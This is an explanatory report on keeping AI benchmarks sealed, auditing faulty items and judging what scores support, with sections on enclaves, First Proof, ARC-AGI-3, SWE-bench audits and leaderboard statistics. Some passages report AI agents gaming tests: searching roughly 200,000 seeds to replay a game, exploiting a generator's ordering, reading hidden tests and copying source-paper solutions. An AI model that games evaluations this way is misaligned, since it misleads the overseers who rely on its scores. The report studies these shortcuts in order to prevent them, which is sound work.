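In the pilot, the evaluators also had to trust Google, which owned the model, ran the cloud computers, and provided the service that signed and verified the attestations. Outsiders could not inspect all of Google's code for running the model because it relied on proprietary functions that would have taken too much engineering to replace. AVERI accepted this limitation. The source code for the enclave's operating system is public and outsiders have validated the build process, but no one could independently reproduce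 the builds because each one requires private signing keys.

The pilot is good evidence that two organisations can run a closed model on a closed test bank and make accidental leaks much less likely. It is weaker evidence that the items would be safe from a model owner determined to see them, because the model owner controlled several of the safeguards. The pilot also used a small model on one graphics chip. The largest models need many machines at once, a case Trask and colleagues leave for future work. Finally, an enclave cannot show that the weights a developer uploads are those of the product it sells.

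### One-time examinations

An evaluator who uses each item only once does not need to keep it secret afterwards. In *LLM Olympiad*, Cruz and Aji (2026) propose an examination of this kind, modelled on the International Mathematical Olympiad, but nobody has run it yet.

The organisers would first publish the rules, including the input format, time limits and scoring. They would then invite researchers to submit tasks, and a small committee would choose among them in secret. Developers would have to submit a frozen version of their system before seeing any task or knowing which types to expect. The organisers would run all the entries in the same harness, publish the scores, and then release the tasks and the code.

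Before the test, the organisers would also publish a hash of an encrypted archive that contains the tasks. Anyone could later compare this hash with that of the released archive. A match would show that the organisers had not changed the tasks after seeing how the systems performed. It would not show that the tasks were good or that nobody had leaked them. Without encryption, people could guess a short question or answer, hash each guess and look for a match.

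Freezing the entries also limits the effect of luck described in the previous section. A developer could still try dozens of variants in private, but it could not use the sealed tasks to choose among them.

The guarantee is weaker for a model that stays on its developer's servers. The developer could update it during the test or pass hard questions to another system. Cruz and Aji would require such developers to commit to a version and finish within a short period, and would repeat some questions to detect changes. They admit that none of this would reveal hidden routing or undisclosed tools, so they would report results for these models separately from those for models the organisers run themselves.

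Wohnig and colleagues apply similar ideas to PeerBench, a permanent service for which they have built a prototype. A contributor writes a test and a program that scores it, and the service records a hash of both. This commitment stops the contributor from rewriting the test after seeing the results. The service then has every registered model take the test once. It eventually retires older tests and publishes their questions, answers and scores so that anyone can compare them with the commitment.

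The fairest comparison would give all the models a new test at the same moment and never use that test again. Developers would then have to wait for the next session, and contributors would have to keep producing new tests. The prototype instead scores new models on request, using tests already in circulation. A company's second model may therefore be tested on questions that the company received when its first model took the same test. Wohnig and colleagues accept that this may contaminate a model's early scores, and treat them as preliminary until the tests that predate the model have been retired.

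PeerBench also relies on the people who write its tests to keep them secret. A contributor holds the questions while they are in use and could pass them to a developer. The design requires contributors to deposit money that they lose if they cheat, and it includes a check for models that do unusually well on one contributor's tests. These measures discourage cheating but do not make it impossible. The hash cannot reveal a leak, because leaking a file does not change its hash.

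### First Proof

First Proof, a project run by mathematicians, has twice tested whether AI systems can prove new results, using a new set of problems each time. According to *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026), each round has ten research problems whose solutions the contributors know but have never posted online.

In the first round of *First Proof*, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) published ten questions from their own research and kept the answers encrypted. They invited anyone to try the questions and released the solutions about a week later, on 13 February 2026. Encryption prevented systems from finding the answers online, but the organisers could not control how people produced their entries. An article from Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences reports that some of the proofs were nearly impossible to check. The organisers also could not always tell how much of the work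 came from the AI and how much from the mathematicians guiding it.

For the second round of First Proof, the organisers set up a nonprofit foundation, ran the tests themselves and had specialists referee every answer. *First Proof Second Batch* (2026) lists four systems: OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and three harnesses that academic teams built around publicly available models. The organisers turned down offers to test companies' most advanced internal models. Nature described the round as the first test to combine research-level questions, problems absent from the training data, and formal grading by mathematicians. The best system got six or seven of the ten questions basically right, according to Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*.

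The second round removed most of the doubt about human help by changing who ran the test, not by hiding the questions better. It could use ordinary commercial models because the questions had to be new to them only once. Now that they have been used, the questions have lost most of their value for testing. Harvard CMSA's *First Proof, Second Batch* (2026) announced that the organisers planned to publish the referees' reports along with the results.

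*Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) reused the First Proof problems and proofs to test whether AI agents could find mistakes in proofs. Because the agents could search the web, the researchers had to block the First Proof website and the code-sharing site GitHub. They also checked which pages the agents had visited, to make sure that no agent had found the referees' reports.

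### Public generators with a private seed

Writing new questions by hand for every test is expensive, but for some subjects a program can generate them. A number called the seed determines all of the program's random choices, so the same seed always produces the same questions and a new seed produces new ones. An evaluator can publish the program and keep only the seed secret.

*Power Systems Agent Benchmark* (Trashchenkov, 2026) uses this method to test how well AI agents (models that can run programs and act over many steps) do electrical engineering. Its 41 families of task include calculating the current in a short circuit and restoring power after a fault. The generator takes a public example and changes its numbers. It keeps the new case only if a reference program can solve it, the scoring program accepts the solution, and no small change to that solution scores higher. Trashchenkov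 describes the result as "auditable in mechanism and private in content".

The operator has to protect the records of a test as well as the seed, because an agent's response to a hidden case can reveal the correct answer. Trashchenkov therefore publishes only summary results. If some cases leak, the operator can easily replace them by choosing a new seed.

The scheme fails if someone can work out the seed. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent playing a game in which it repeatedly chose among options with unknown rewards. The agent could see and vary the seed, which was an ordinary setting. It tried about 200,000 seeds, found one that reproduced the opening of the game, and then picked the best option in every round. The operator therefore has to hide the seed and choose it from a range too large to search.

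A generator can reveal its answers even when the seed is secret. In another case that Shao and colleagues examined, agents had to work out from data which variables caused which others. The generator always listed causes before their effects, and an agent that exploited this order scored 0.639, compared with 0.018 without it. Publishing the generator helps outsiders find such flaws, but also helps developers do so.

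Developers can use a public generator to produce endless practice material, which is a bigger limitation for a generality claim. A high score then shows that a system can solve new cases of a familiar kind. This is better evidence than a score on memorised cases, but it gives little evidence of how the system would handle kinds of task the developer did not prepare for. The proposed Olympiad is stronger in this respect because it would keep even the types of task secret.

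Some tests ask for a program rather than an answer, so neither side has to send the other its model or its hidden data. *HEP-Ex-Bench* (Novák, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives an agent simulated particle-physics data and up to seven and a half hours to write an analysis program. It then freezes the program and runs it offline on 10 to 40 hidden datasets, depending on the task, each with different true values. A program that simply reports the Higgs boson's real mass of 125 GeV, for example, will be wrong on a dataset where the simulated mass is 115 GeV.

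On average, Gemini 4 Argon scored 60% as high as the experts' own analyses, GPT-6 Astra 38% and Claude Opus 5.5 31%. The developers of these models received the task description and the practice data but never the hidden datasets, so the same datasets can be used to test later models. The method works only for tasks where a program can do the final work, which excludes conversation, judgement and most writing.

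### Keeping the answers from the system under test

A test bank can be secret from the developer but still accessible to the model being tested. This is a particular risk with agents because they may be able to open files on the computer where the evaluator keeps the answers, whereas a model that only answers questions sees only what the evaluator sends it.

Shao and colleagues looked for this problem in 2,385 records of agents working on 15 benchmarks. They used a language model to judge, for each record, whether the test left a shortcut open, whether the agent used it, and whether the agent earned credit as a result. In eight of the benchmarks, they found cases involving material that the evaluators had meant to withhold. In a task from the software project Ansible, for instance, the agent could read both the hidden tests and the code after human programmers had completed the task.

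The highest rate of misleading results was in Frontier Science, a set of research problems. Of 494 successful attempts, Shao and colleagues judged 331, or 67%, to have earned credit through a shortcut. Most of these agents had found the scientific paper the problem came from and copied its solution, rather than opening a hidden file. On a subset of the problems, scores were 0.447 lower, on a scale from 0 to 1, when the agents had no access to the source paper. An evaluator who allows web access therefore has to check whether either the item or its answer is online.

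These figures do not show how common the problem is in agent benchmarks generally. For five of the benchmarks, Shao and colleagues examined only records that already looked suspicious, and several others had no misleading results. On 53 hand-labelled Frontier Science records, 94% of the copying their automated judge reported was real, but the judge missed about a quarter of the cases. The audit does show that such shortcuts exist in well-known benchmarks and can account for a large part of a score.

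An agent can ignore an instruction not to look at the answers. Trashchenkov removes the answer key and the scoring code from the package that the agent receives, then runs the agent in a sandbox, a closed-off environment with no route to the benchmark's own files. The scoring happens elsewhere, after the agent has finished. Novák and colleagues similarly run the frozen programs in isolation, and they also check the records of each agent's session for attempts to reach the hidden values.

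An enclave keeps the test items from the developer, but the evaluator must still arrange the files inside it so that the model cannot reach the answers. Trask and colleagues speculate that an enclave would shut down if a model altered its own harness, because the hashes would no longer match. But in the procedure they describe, the enclave computes the hashes as the software loads, so it would need further checks to detect a change during the test. Comparing hashes would also not detect a model reading an answer, because reading does not change the software.

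### Can outsiders scrutinise a secret test?

Keeping test items secret makes cheating harder, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether the questions are ambiguous, the answer key contains errors or the selection favours one kind of system. They have to trust whoever holds the items, who may have interests of their own. Some researchers conclude that benchmarks should be fully public and that evaluators should constantly add new items to deal with contamination. Others think complete secrecy is the only way to get a meaningful score from models that can memorise almost anything.

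One compromise is to release the items later, as First Proof does and the Olympiad would. Outsiders can then check every question and recompute every score. But the press may already have reported the score by the time someone finds a mistake, and the evaluator has to write new items for the next test. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which tests face-recognition software on hidden images, often keeps the images secret even after the test.

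Another compromise is to show reviewers a random sample. PeerBench gives them small parts of a live test as images that are hard to copy. The reviewers check that these parts match the contributor's commitment and that the scoring is right. PeerBench selects the parts using a public source of random numbers, so the contributor cannot prepare a few good questions for inspection. The contributor has to commit to each question separately, because a single hash of the whole test can be checked only against the whole test.

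The size of the sample determines what reviewers are likely to find. If 10% of the questions in a large bank are faulty and reviewers see 20 at random, the chance that they see at least one faulty question is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. If only 1% are faulty, the chance is about 18%. A small sample can therefore reveal a bad test bank, but it is likely to miss a few bad questions in a good one. A larger sample reveals more faulty questions but also exposes more of the test to people who might leak it.

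Truong and colleagues favour keeping a test's questions, answers and exact scoring rules private, but publishing what the test is supposed to measure and the evidence that it does so. The SAT works largely this way. Its publisher keeps current questions secret but releases detailed specifications and studies of how well scores predict college grades. NIST likewise publishes its testing protocols and analyses of the errors that systems make.

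Publishing a description of the test while keeping its questions hidden lets critics argue about whether it measures general ability. But they can't find errors in the answer key, and they have to take the evaluator's word that the questions fit the description. They rely on that word much less if a public generator produces the questions, because they can read its code and generate samples. For questions written by people, the only complete check is to publish them, after which the evaluator needs a new set.

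## Why people write, check and renew the tests

A newly written question may still be a poor one, even if the evaluator keeps it secret. ARC-AGI-3, the benchmark of small games without instructions, is a useful example of the work that goes into a test item, because ARC Prize has published an unusually full account of how it made and tested the games.

### Making the games

In each game the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. A game has at least six levels, and later levels combine ideas from earlier ones.

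ARC Prize set up its own studio to make the games. In Push to Talk's *To Prove We Haven't Reached AGI, the ARC Prize Foundation Built a Game Studio*, its president, Gregory Kamradt, says it had to hire eleven game developers, and recruiting, paying and checking them took far more work than he expected. A developer writes a half-page description, the rest of the team criticises it, and the developer builds a prototype for colleagues to play. If it works, people who have never seen the game try it, and the game is finished only if enough of them can beat it.

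Under the design rules in the benchmark's paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a game may draw on a basic grasp of objects, shapes, simple physics and purposeful movement. It may not use letters, numbers or conventions such as green for "go", so a player's language and culture should make little difference. Each game must also differ from existing video games and from the rest of the set. To test this in practice, ARC Prize asks whether one program could solve two of its games and be no more than half the combined length of two separate solutions. If so, the games are probably too alike.

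Software then searches for games that a player could beat by accident. It plays each game at random for up to a million steps and must not beat any level after the first. ARC Prize also maps the states that a game can reach and estimates how often random play would win a level, with a limit of 1 in 10,000. ARC Prize allows lucky wins on the first level, which serves as a tutorial. In a public game called ls20, random play beats that level once in 355 tries.

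### Trying the games on people

ARC Prize tested the games three days a week at a centre in San Francisco. The participants were members of the public, and nobody told them the study concerned AI. Each received $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for every game solved. They had one attempt at each game and about 20 minutes to play it, with a hard limit of 30.

The single attempt matters because the benchmark measures how people and machines learn something new. ARC Prize had collected many plays online during a preview of the benchmark, but decided not to base its scoring on them because some players might have tried a game anonymously before logging in, according to its *ARC-AGI-3 Preview 30-Day Learnings*.

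A game can enter the benchmark only if at least two of about ten testers, each working alone, complete every level. When too few testers finish a game, its developer studies recordings to see where people got stuck and revises it. The paper reports 486 participants and 414 candidate games, of which ARC Prize kept 135.

ARC Prize says that humans can solve 100% of the games. This means that some people can solve each game, but it is easy to misread as saying that anyone can. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists the plays and solutions for each of the 25 public games, which are easier than the private ones. These add up to 145 solutions in 342 plays, or 42%. All ten players finished one game, but only 2 of 14 finished another, and only six of the 25 games were solved by more than half of their players.

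With so few testers, some very hard games will pass. If one person in ten can solve a game, the chance that at least two of ten testers solve it is 1 − 0.9¹⁰ − 10 × 0.1 × 0.9⁹, or about 26%. If one person in five can solve it, the chance is 62%. A game that fails can also be revised and tested again.

The scores of 100% for humans and under 1% for AI at launch measure different things. The human figure counts a game as solved if any two testers solved it, while a system's score reflects its own performance on every game. An ordinary person who played all 135 games would probably score well below 100%. In *momom2's Shortform*, a forum user calls the contrast "basically p-hacking", which means choosing an analysis to get a striking result. That goes too far, since ARC Prize states its rule openly and has released the recordings for the public games.

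The human baseline used for scoring is more demanding than the phrase "human level" suggests. For each level, ARC Prize ranks the people who completed it by how many actions they took and uses the middle person as the standard. It divides that person's action count by the system's and squares the result, so a system that needs ten times as many actions gets 1% for the level. People who didn't finish the level are left out of the ranking, so if four of ten testers finish, the standard is the one with the third-fewest actions, who did better than most of the people tested.

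At launch, the standard was the second-best player's score. ARC Prize later replaced this with the median because one lucky run could set a standard that careful players had no fair chance of reaching. An evaluator who changes the scoring after seeing results has some of the same freedom as a developer who picks its own scoring rule. ARC Prize announced and explained the change, and reported that it raised scores by only about half a percentage point for both people and machines.

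### How a flawed item distorts a score

Programming benchmarks offer clear examples of faulty items, because anyone can read the tests that decide whether an answer is right. In SWE-bench, a model receives a description of a problem in a real open-source project and has to change the code to solve it. The change must pass tests the model has not seen, which programmers wrote to go with the original human solution.

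OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an item whose tests require a function named `get_annotation`, a name the problem description never mentions. A model that solves the problem with a differently named function fails. In another item, the description covers one fault but the tests check repairs to three, so a model that fixes only the described fault also fails.

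Such an item can also raise the score of a system that has seen the solution. OpenAI found that its model GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. One of them required a parameter named `edit_only`, which the task description did not specify. In its written reasoning, the model recalled that a later version of the software had added this parameter. An item of this kind penalises a capable system that has no memory of the project.

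A few bad items matter more as systems improve, because they account for a larger share of the failures. Suppose 10 of the 100 items in a bank reject every correct answer. A system that solves 40% of the sound items scores 36%, and 10 of its 64 failures come from bad items. A system that solves 95% of the sound items scores 85.5%, and 10 of its 14.5 failures come from bad items. A bank that was good enough to track early progress may therefore be unable to show how close a strong system is to answering everything correctly.

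### What four audits found

OpenAI's second audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, examined SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor. *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* records how Epoch AI, a research institute, revised its bank of mostly unpublished mathematics problems, which OpenAI had helped fund. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) describes the broadest check, in which an AI agent read tasks from many benchmarks and looked for faults.

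| Test bank | Who checked it | What they examined | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | OpenAI, with at least six engineers per problem | 138 of the 500 problems, chosen because OpenAI's model o3 did not solve them consistently | Material flaws in 59.4% of the 138 |
| SWE-bench Pro | OpenAI, with AI agents and a researcher, and separately with five engineers per task | 286 tasks that a software filter had picked from the 731 public ones | 200 broken tasks by the first method and 249 by the second, or about 30% of the 731 |
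| FrontierMath | Epoch AI, with AI assistance and human review | The full set of 350 problems | Errors addressed in 42% |
| 168 benchmarks | Wang and colleagues, with an agent running Claude Opus 4.7 | 34,285 tasks | Major issues in 25.7% |

The 59.4% figure comes from OpenAI's audit of 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that o3 often failed. Faulty problems are bound to be common in such a sample, so the figure does not show that most of the benchmark is faulty. The audit found 82 faulty problems, or 16.4% of the full 500, and this is a minimum because it did not cover the other 362. It was also likely to miss problems whose tests are too lenient, because o3 would usually have passed them and they would not have been in the sample.

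People had already checked these problems. To create SWE-bench Verified in 2024, OpenAI had three experts review each of 1,699 problems and kept only 500. After the new audit, it stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and advised other developers to use SWE-bench Pro. It withdrew that advice when it found the faults in SWE-bench Pro.

The engineers examined 286 tasks from the public set of SWE-bench Pro and judged 249 of them to be broken. That is 87% of the tasks they examined, but 34% of the public set. The 34% figure describes the set as a whole, although it leaves out any broken tasks that the filter missed.

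The best models' scores on these public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If about 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that scores 80.3% must have passed some of the broken ones. Some of the broken tasks have tests that accept incomplete work. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the ranking firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models were copying solutions from the projects' edit histories.

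OpenAI competes on these benchmarks, so it isn't a disinterested auditor, but the items are public and others can check them for faults. The forum post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* reports an audit of the entire set that found 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable, a narrower category than "broken". It also says the benchmark's maintainers did not reply to a report of the problem. Audits do little good unless someone takes responsibility for correcting the faults they find.

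Epoch AI corrected 135 of FrontierMath's 350 problems and removed another 12, which together make up 42% of the whole bank. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) calls the errors "small but critical" and reports that all scores rose on the corrected set while the ranking of models stayed similar. The old version therefore ranked models reasonably well but was a poor measure of how much mathematics they could do, which is what a generality claim usually depends on. Scores on the old and new versions are also not comparable, because part of the rise comes from the corrections.

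The 25.7% figure in the audit by Wang and colleagues is an AI agent's judgement. When people checked 56 of the agent's major findings, they fully confirmed 73% and at least partly confirmed 91%. The agent also misses faults. A version running an earlier model found 14 of the 21 issues that the maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2, a benchmark of command-line tasks, had independently fixed. The true rate could therefore be higher or lower. The measured rate ranges from 13% of tasks in mathematics to about 42% in medicine and in safety. The benchmarks came from five companies' model launches and one conference, so the average does not describe AI benchmarks in general.

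Removing the flagged tasks raised average scores on SWE-bench Verified by 9.9% and changed some models' rankings. The higher scores alone do not confirm that those tasks were faulty, because removing any group of tasks that models often fail would also raise scores.

### When sound items wear out

A test bank can lose its value even if every item in it is correct. The first two ARC-AGI benchmarks used coloured-grid puzzles, and the ones used for official scores were kept private. ARC Prize now believes that leading models have trained on so many similar puzzles, by accident or design, that they need little new reasoning to solve the private ones. A developer can have a model invent puzzles, solve them and check the solutions, then train on the results, and repeat this millions of times.

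ARC Prize's evidence comes from a test of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The model received the puzzles as grids of numbers, and the prompt included neither the benchmark's name nor the colour each number stood for. The model's reasoning still used the benchmark's colour code, with 3 for green and 6 for magenta. This suggests the model knew the format well, but it does not show that the private puzzles had leaked or how much the familiarity raised the score.

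For ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize therefore made the private games unlike the public ones, with rules that mostly do not appear in the public set, and published only 25 of the 135 games. Replacing old items with new ones of the same kind would not have been enough, because practice on the old items would still have helped with the new ones.

### Whether people have to do the work

In a human-maintained test bank, people write or select the items, measure how other people perform on them, and decide when to correct or retire them. Models could now do much of this work more cheaply.

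Models cannot replace human test-takers in measuring human performance. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model used fewer actions than the median tested human on 96% of levels, a comparison that required testing people. A model could estimate how people would do, but the estimate would need checking against people's actual results.

People write the tests to avoid building in the blind spots of the system being tested. If that system, or another trained on much the same material, writes the test, it will tend to leave out kinds of problem that the tested system handles poorly. The answer key may also contain mistaken beliefs that the tested system holds. These flaws are particularly damaging when the test is meant to support a claim of generality.

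The SWE-bench Pro audit offers weak evidence of such a blind spot. The engineers named overly lenient tests as the most common issue in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% for the AI agents and their supervising researcher. Lenient tests inflate AI systems' scores. But the engineers were also more likely than the agents to call a task broken, and they may sometimes have been too strict.

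Testing people need not be the expensive part of relying on them, although cost is the most obvious objection. If each of the 486 participants came once, ARC Prize paid roughly $56,000 to $68,000 in attendance fees. It estimates that running one leading model through the full set costs tens of thousands of dollars, so the fees were about what it would cost to test a few models. The studio that designed the games probably cost much more.

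Human error is a stronger objection, since the experts who vetted SWE-bench Verified missed dozens of faults. *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers* notes that the first reviewers of Humanity's Last Exam, a large set of expert questions, did not have to verify the reasoning behind an answer if this would take more than five minutes. The paper also attributes the problem partly to the incentives given to question writers. Any test bank that favours questions current models get wrong is prone to such errors, because a wrong answer key makes a good model appear to fail.

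Some questions are also so difficult that very few people can check them. A typical FrontierMath problem takes a specialist several hours, and the hardest take days. Expert mathematicians had written and vetted the problems, yet in May 2026 an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of them. Epoch AI said in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that it believed most of the flags were valid, but it completed a human review before releasing the corrected set a month later.

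That episode is evidence against relying on people alone, but it also shows what they can contribute when models do most of the searching. A false alarm wastes a reviewer's time, whereas a wrong "correction" damages the test, so it makes sense to have software look for faults and people decide what to change. Epoch AI divides the work similarly for a collection of unsolved mathematics problems. A program checks a model's solution, but *About FrontierMath* (2026) says that the published total goes up only after a mathematician has confirmed the solution.

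### Tests that models write and judge

*Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (Marro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to compare models when people can no longer write the questions or verify whole answers. The method relies on specific errors often being easy to check even when a full solution is not. For example, a person who could not certify a 50-page proof may be able to see that a counterexample refutes one of its steps.

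They tried the method on eight models, ranging from the old and weak GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.2, in five steps:

1. Each model writes one question in each of 44 areas of mathematics, with its own answer, which gives 352 questions.
2. The other models look for faults. If the judges uphold a single objection to a question or its author's answer, the question is dropped.
3. The other models answer the questions that remain. For each answer, the question's author either accepts it or points to a specific error or gap.
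4. If there is a dispute, the two models argue their cases, and the models not involved in it vote. A unanimous vote is final.
5. If the vote is split, people with advanced degrees in mathematics or computer science decide. This took them about 90 hours in all.

An answer counts as correct if no objection to it succeeds. Marro and colleagues then estimate each model's strength, β, and each question's difficulty, θ, from the successes and failures, so nobody has to rate the questions in advance. The chance that a model succeeds on a question is 1/(1 + e^−(β − θ)), which is 50% when strength and difficulty are equal and higher when strength exceeds difficulty.

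The resulting ranking of the models was close to their rankings on three mathematics competitions written by people, with rank correlations of 0.82 to 0.85, where 1 means an identical order. Marro and colleagues then replaced the human adjudicators with models. The rankings barely changed, with correlations of at least 0.98, even when the adjudicator was GPT-3.5, which was by far the worst at answering the questions. This is good evidence that judging a narrow dispute in mathematics takes much less ability than solving the problem.

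It is weaker evidence that people are unnecessary. The human adjudicators saw only disputes on which the judging models had disagreed, so all versions of the ranking shared the unchallenged answers and the judges' unanimous verdicts, which made similar results more likely. The eight models also differed so much in ability that even a rough method should get most of the order right.

The method is least able to detect mistakes that all the models share. If every critic misses an error, the answer counts as correct and no person sees it. Marro and colleagues looked for signs of undetected errors by having another model judge whether surviving answers to the same question conflicted. Only 160 of 3,779 pairs did, almost none of them among the strongest models. But models that make the same mistake give answers that agree, so this check cannot rule out shared mistakes.

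So far the method has been tried only in mathematics, where errors can usually be pinpointed. It also has no human baseline, so a developer could use the ranking to argue that its system is better at mathematics than rival systems, but not that it has reached human level.

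## What a score on a sealed bank can support

Suppose an evaluator gives a finished system 120 sound, sealed tasks, and the system solves 60% of them. Treating this score as evidence of general ability means generalizing first to similar tasks that the evaluator didn't use, and then to tasks of quite different kinds. If the evaluator has used the same tasks before, developers may have learned something from the earlier scores. Statistics can measure the uncertainty in some of these steps but not all.

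### From 120 tasks to others like them

If the 120 tasks are a random draw from a large bank, the score depends partly on which tasks were drawn. For a score of 60%, the standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 120), or about 4.5 percentage points. The 95% interval extends about 9 points either way, so the system's accuracy on the whole bank could plausibly be anywhere from 51% to 69%.

A comparison between two such sets is even less certain, because luck affects both scores. The standard error of the difference is √2 × 4.5, or 6.3 points, which gives a 95% range of about 12 points in either direction. A system that is equally good at both sets could easily score 60% on one and 50% on the other.

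When ARC Prize checks an open-source submission, it compares the results on the public and semi-private tasks and accepts a new score only if they are in "good agreement". Its *Official Testing Policy* sets a different limit on the gap for each version of the benchmark.

| Version | Largest gap allowed | How ARC Prize compares the two sets |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 10 points | Public tasks are easier |
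| ARC-AGI-2 | 3 points | Difficulty is closely matched |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 15 points | Public games are harder |

The 3-point limit would be far too strict if the ARC-AGI-2 sets were independent draws. Each set has 120 tasks, so a system with a true accuracy of 60% would then get two scores within 3 points of each other only about a third of the time, and ARC Prize would reject most honest submissions.

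ARC Prize set the strict limit because it had balanced the difficulty of the sets. According to its paper *ARC-AGI-2*, it did this using tests on more than 400 people and on existing AI systems, and it expects scores to differ by less than 1 point unless a system has overfitted. An overfitted system has adapted to particular tasks in a way that doesn't help with new ones.

Matching the difficulty removes part of the uncertainty. A score varies because one draw may contain more hard tasks than another, and also because a system may solve a given task on one try and fail it on the next. If pᵢ is the system's chance of solving task i, and p is the average of these chances, then

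p(1 − p) = average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) + variance of pᵢ.

The left side is the 0.6 × 0.4 in the calculation above. When two sets have the same mix of easy and hard tasks, the variance term no longer contributes to the difference between their scores.

Suppose each set has 72 tasks that the system solves 90% of the time and 48 that it solves 15% of the time. The system's average score is still 60%, but the 95% range for the difference falls from 12 points to 8. If the chances are 98% and 3%, the range is just under 4 points, and the system would meet the 3-point limit more than 85% of the time. The limit is therefore reasonable only for closely matched sets and systems that behave consistently. ARC Prize matched the sets largely on human results, and different tasks may be hard for a model. ARC Prize also uses a single run for each score. Averaging several runs would reduce the effect of inconsistent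 answers but would not correct for a lucky choice of tasks.

The public and semi-private ARC-AGI-1 sets were not matched, and a system's scores on the two can differ widely. ARC Prize's *Introducing the ARC-AGI Public Leaderboard* gives results for five systems on both sets. A program that used GPT-4o to write and refine solutions scored 42% on the public tasks and 43% on the semi-private ones, but the winner of the 2020 contest scored 39% and 17%. ARC Prize suggested that such gaps could come from small samples, contamination, overfitting to the public examples or easier public tasks, among other things. A 22-point gap is too large to be due to chance, but we can't tell from the two scores alone which of the other explanations is right.

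A fixed limit on the gap between public and semi-private scores also detects very little when scores are low. A system that scores 9% on the public tasks of ARC-AGI-1 cannot exceed the 10-point limit, however much worse it does on the semi-private ones. On ARC-AGI-3, any system that scores below 15% on both sets will pass.

The 15-point limit has to be generous because ARC-AGI-3 has only 25 public games. If a system averages 60% on them and each game is scored from 0 to 100%, the 95% interval for the public score alone could extend as much as 19 points either way. The relative difficulty of the sets is also uncertain, because the policy treats the public games as harder, while earlier descriptions of the benchmark called them easier. Both may be right, since games that are easy for people can be hard for models.

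Comparisons between two systems are more precise when both take the same tasks. Suppose one scores 60% and the other 55% on the same 120 tasks, and their results differ on 18 of them. The 95% interval for the difference extends about 7 points either way, so the 5-point lead could be luck. Even large tests often fail to separate the leaders. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, examined a photo-rating competition with 8,400 final test items. After correcting for the number of comparisons, they found that the top entry differed significantly from only two of the next nine. Launch announcements seldom include this kind of check, and Gevers and colleagues cite surveys finding that most uses of AI benchmarks omitted significance tests.

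### From one test to many

An evaluator who tests many systems on the same items gives luck more chances to produce a misleading score. If the developers fixed all k systems without any information from the test, a standard result limits the damage. For a test with n items,

Pr(at least one score is wrong by more than ε) ≤ 2k · exp(−2ε²n).

Hoeffding's inequality gives the limit for a single system, and the union bound multiplies it by k. Setting the right side to 5% and solving for ε gives a margin of √(ln(40k) / (2n)), which covers all k scores with 95% confidence.

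| Systems tested | Margin with 1,000 items | Margin with 120 items |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.3 points | 12.4 points |
| 100 | 6.4 points | 18.6 points |
| 10,000 | 8.0 points | 23.2 points |

The margin for one system on 120 items is wider than the 9 points calculated earlier because Hoeffding's inequality holds whatever the system's true accuracy. The margins grow only with the logarithm of the number of systems, k, so they grow slowly. An evaluator with 1,000 items could test 10,000 systems and still get useful scores.

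This guarantee no longer applies once developers use earlier scores to decide what to submit next. Blum and Hardt illustrate the problem with a simple attack. For example, a contestant who knows nothing about the subject could submit 100 lists of random answers to a test of 1,000 yes-or-no questions and keep the lists that score at least 50%, which by luck are right slightly more than half the time. The contestant then answers each question with the majority vote of those lists.

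The vote combines the lucky guesses from all the lists, so the final answers will score about 57% on the bank, even though the contestant would get only 50% on new questions. Starting with 400 random lists would raise the score to about 64%. The gap between the bank score and 50% grows in proportion to √(k/n), where k is the number of submissions and n is the number of questions, so four times as many submissions double it.

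The union bound fails here because it covers only the systems the evaluator tested. When each submission depends on earlier scores, slightly different scores would have led to different submissions, and a guarantee has to cover those too. If a developer chooses between two options after each of 100 scores, there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible paths. Replacing k with 2ᵏ in the margin formula makes the logarithm proportional to k, which again gives an error of order √(k/n).

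One remedy is to limit how often developers can learn from a test. ARC Prize tells developers not to use its evaluations as a development tool or expect repeated rounds of testing and improvement. Another remedy is to reveal less each time.

### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt designed the Ladder for competitions on sites such as Kaggle, where teams submit predictions and see their scores on a public leaderboard. It has four steps:

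1. The organiser keeps a record of each team's best published score.
2. When the team submits a new entry, the organiser scores it privately.
3. If the new score beats the published one by more than a set margin, the organiser publishes it, rounded to a multiple of that margin.
4. If it does not, the organiser shows the old score again, and the team learns only that the entry was not enough of an improvement.

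With a margin of 5 points, a team can see at most about 20 improvements, however many entries it submits. This greatly reduces the number of paths the guarantee has to cover. Blum and Hardt prove that the error in the best published score is at most of the order of (log(kn)/n)^(1/3), so it again depends on the number of entries only through a logarithm. They also prove that no method can achieve an error of lower order than √(log k / n).

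The guarantee is still too loose to be useful for a test of ordinary size. With 1,000 items and 100 entries, their formula allows an error of more than 30 points at 95% confidence, whatever margin the organiser chooses. The Ladder did much better in experiments. When Blum and Hardt ran their own attack with 4,000 questions on a version that sets the margin from the data, the error was no larger than expected from the luckiest of k random lists. They also applied it to 1,785 real entries in the photo-rating competition, and the rankings hardly differed from Kaggle's, so an honest team would have lost little.

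A team can weaken the protection by opening several accounts, since the organiser keeps a separate record for each. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) derives a guarantee in which the number of test items needed grows roughly in proportion to the number of accounts.

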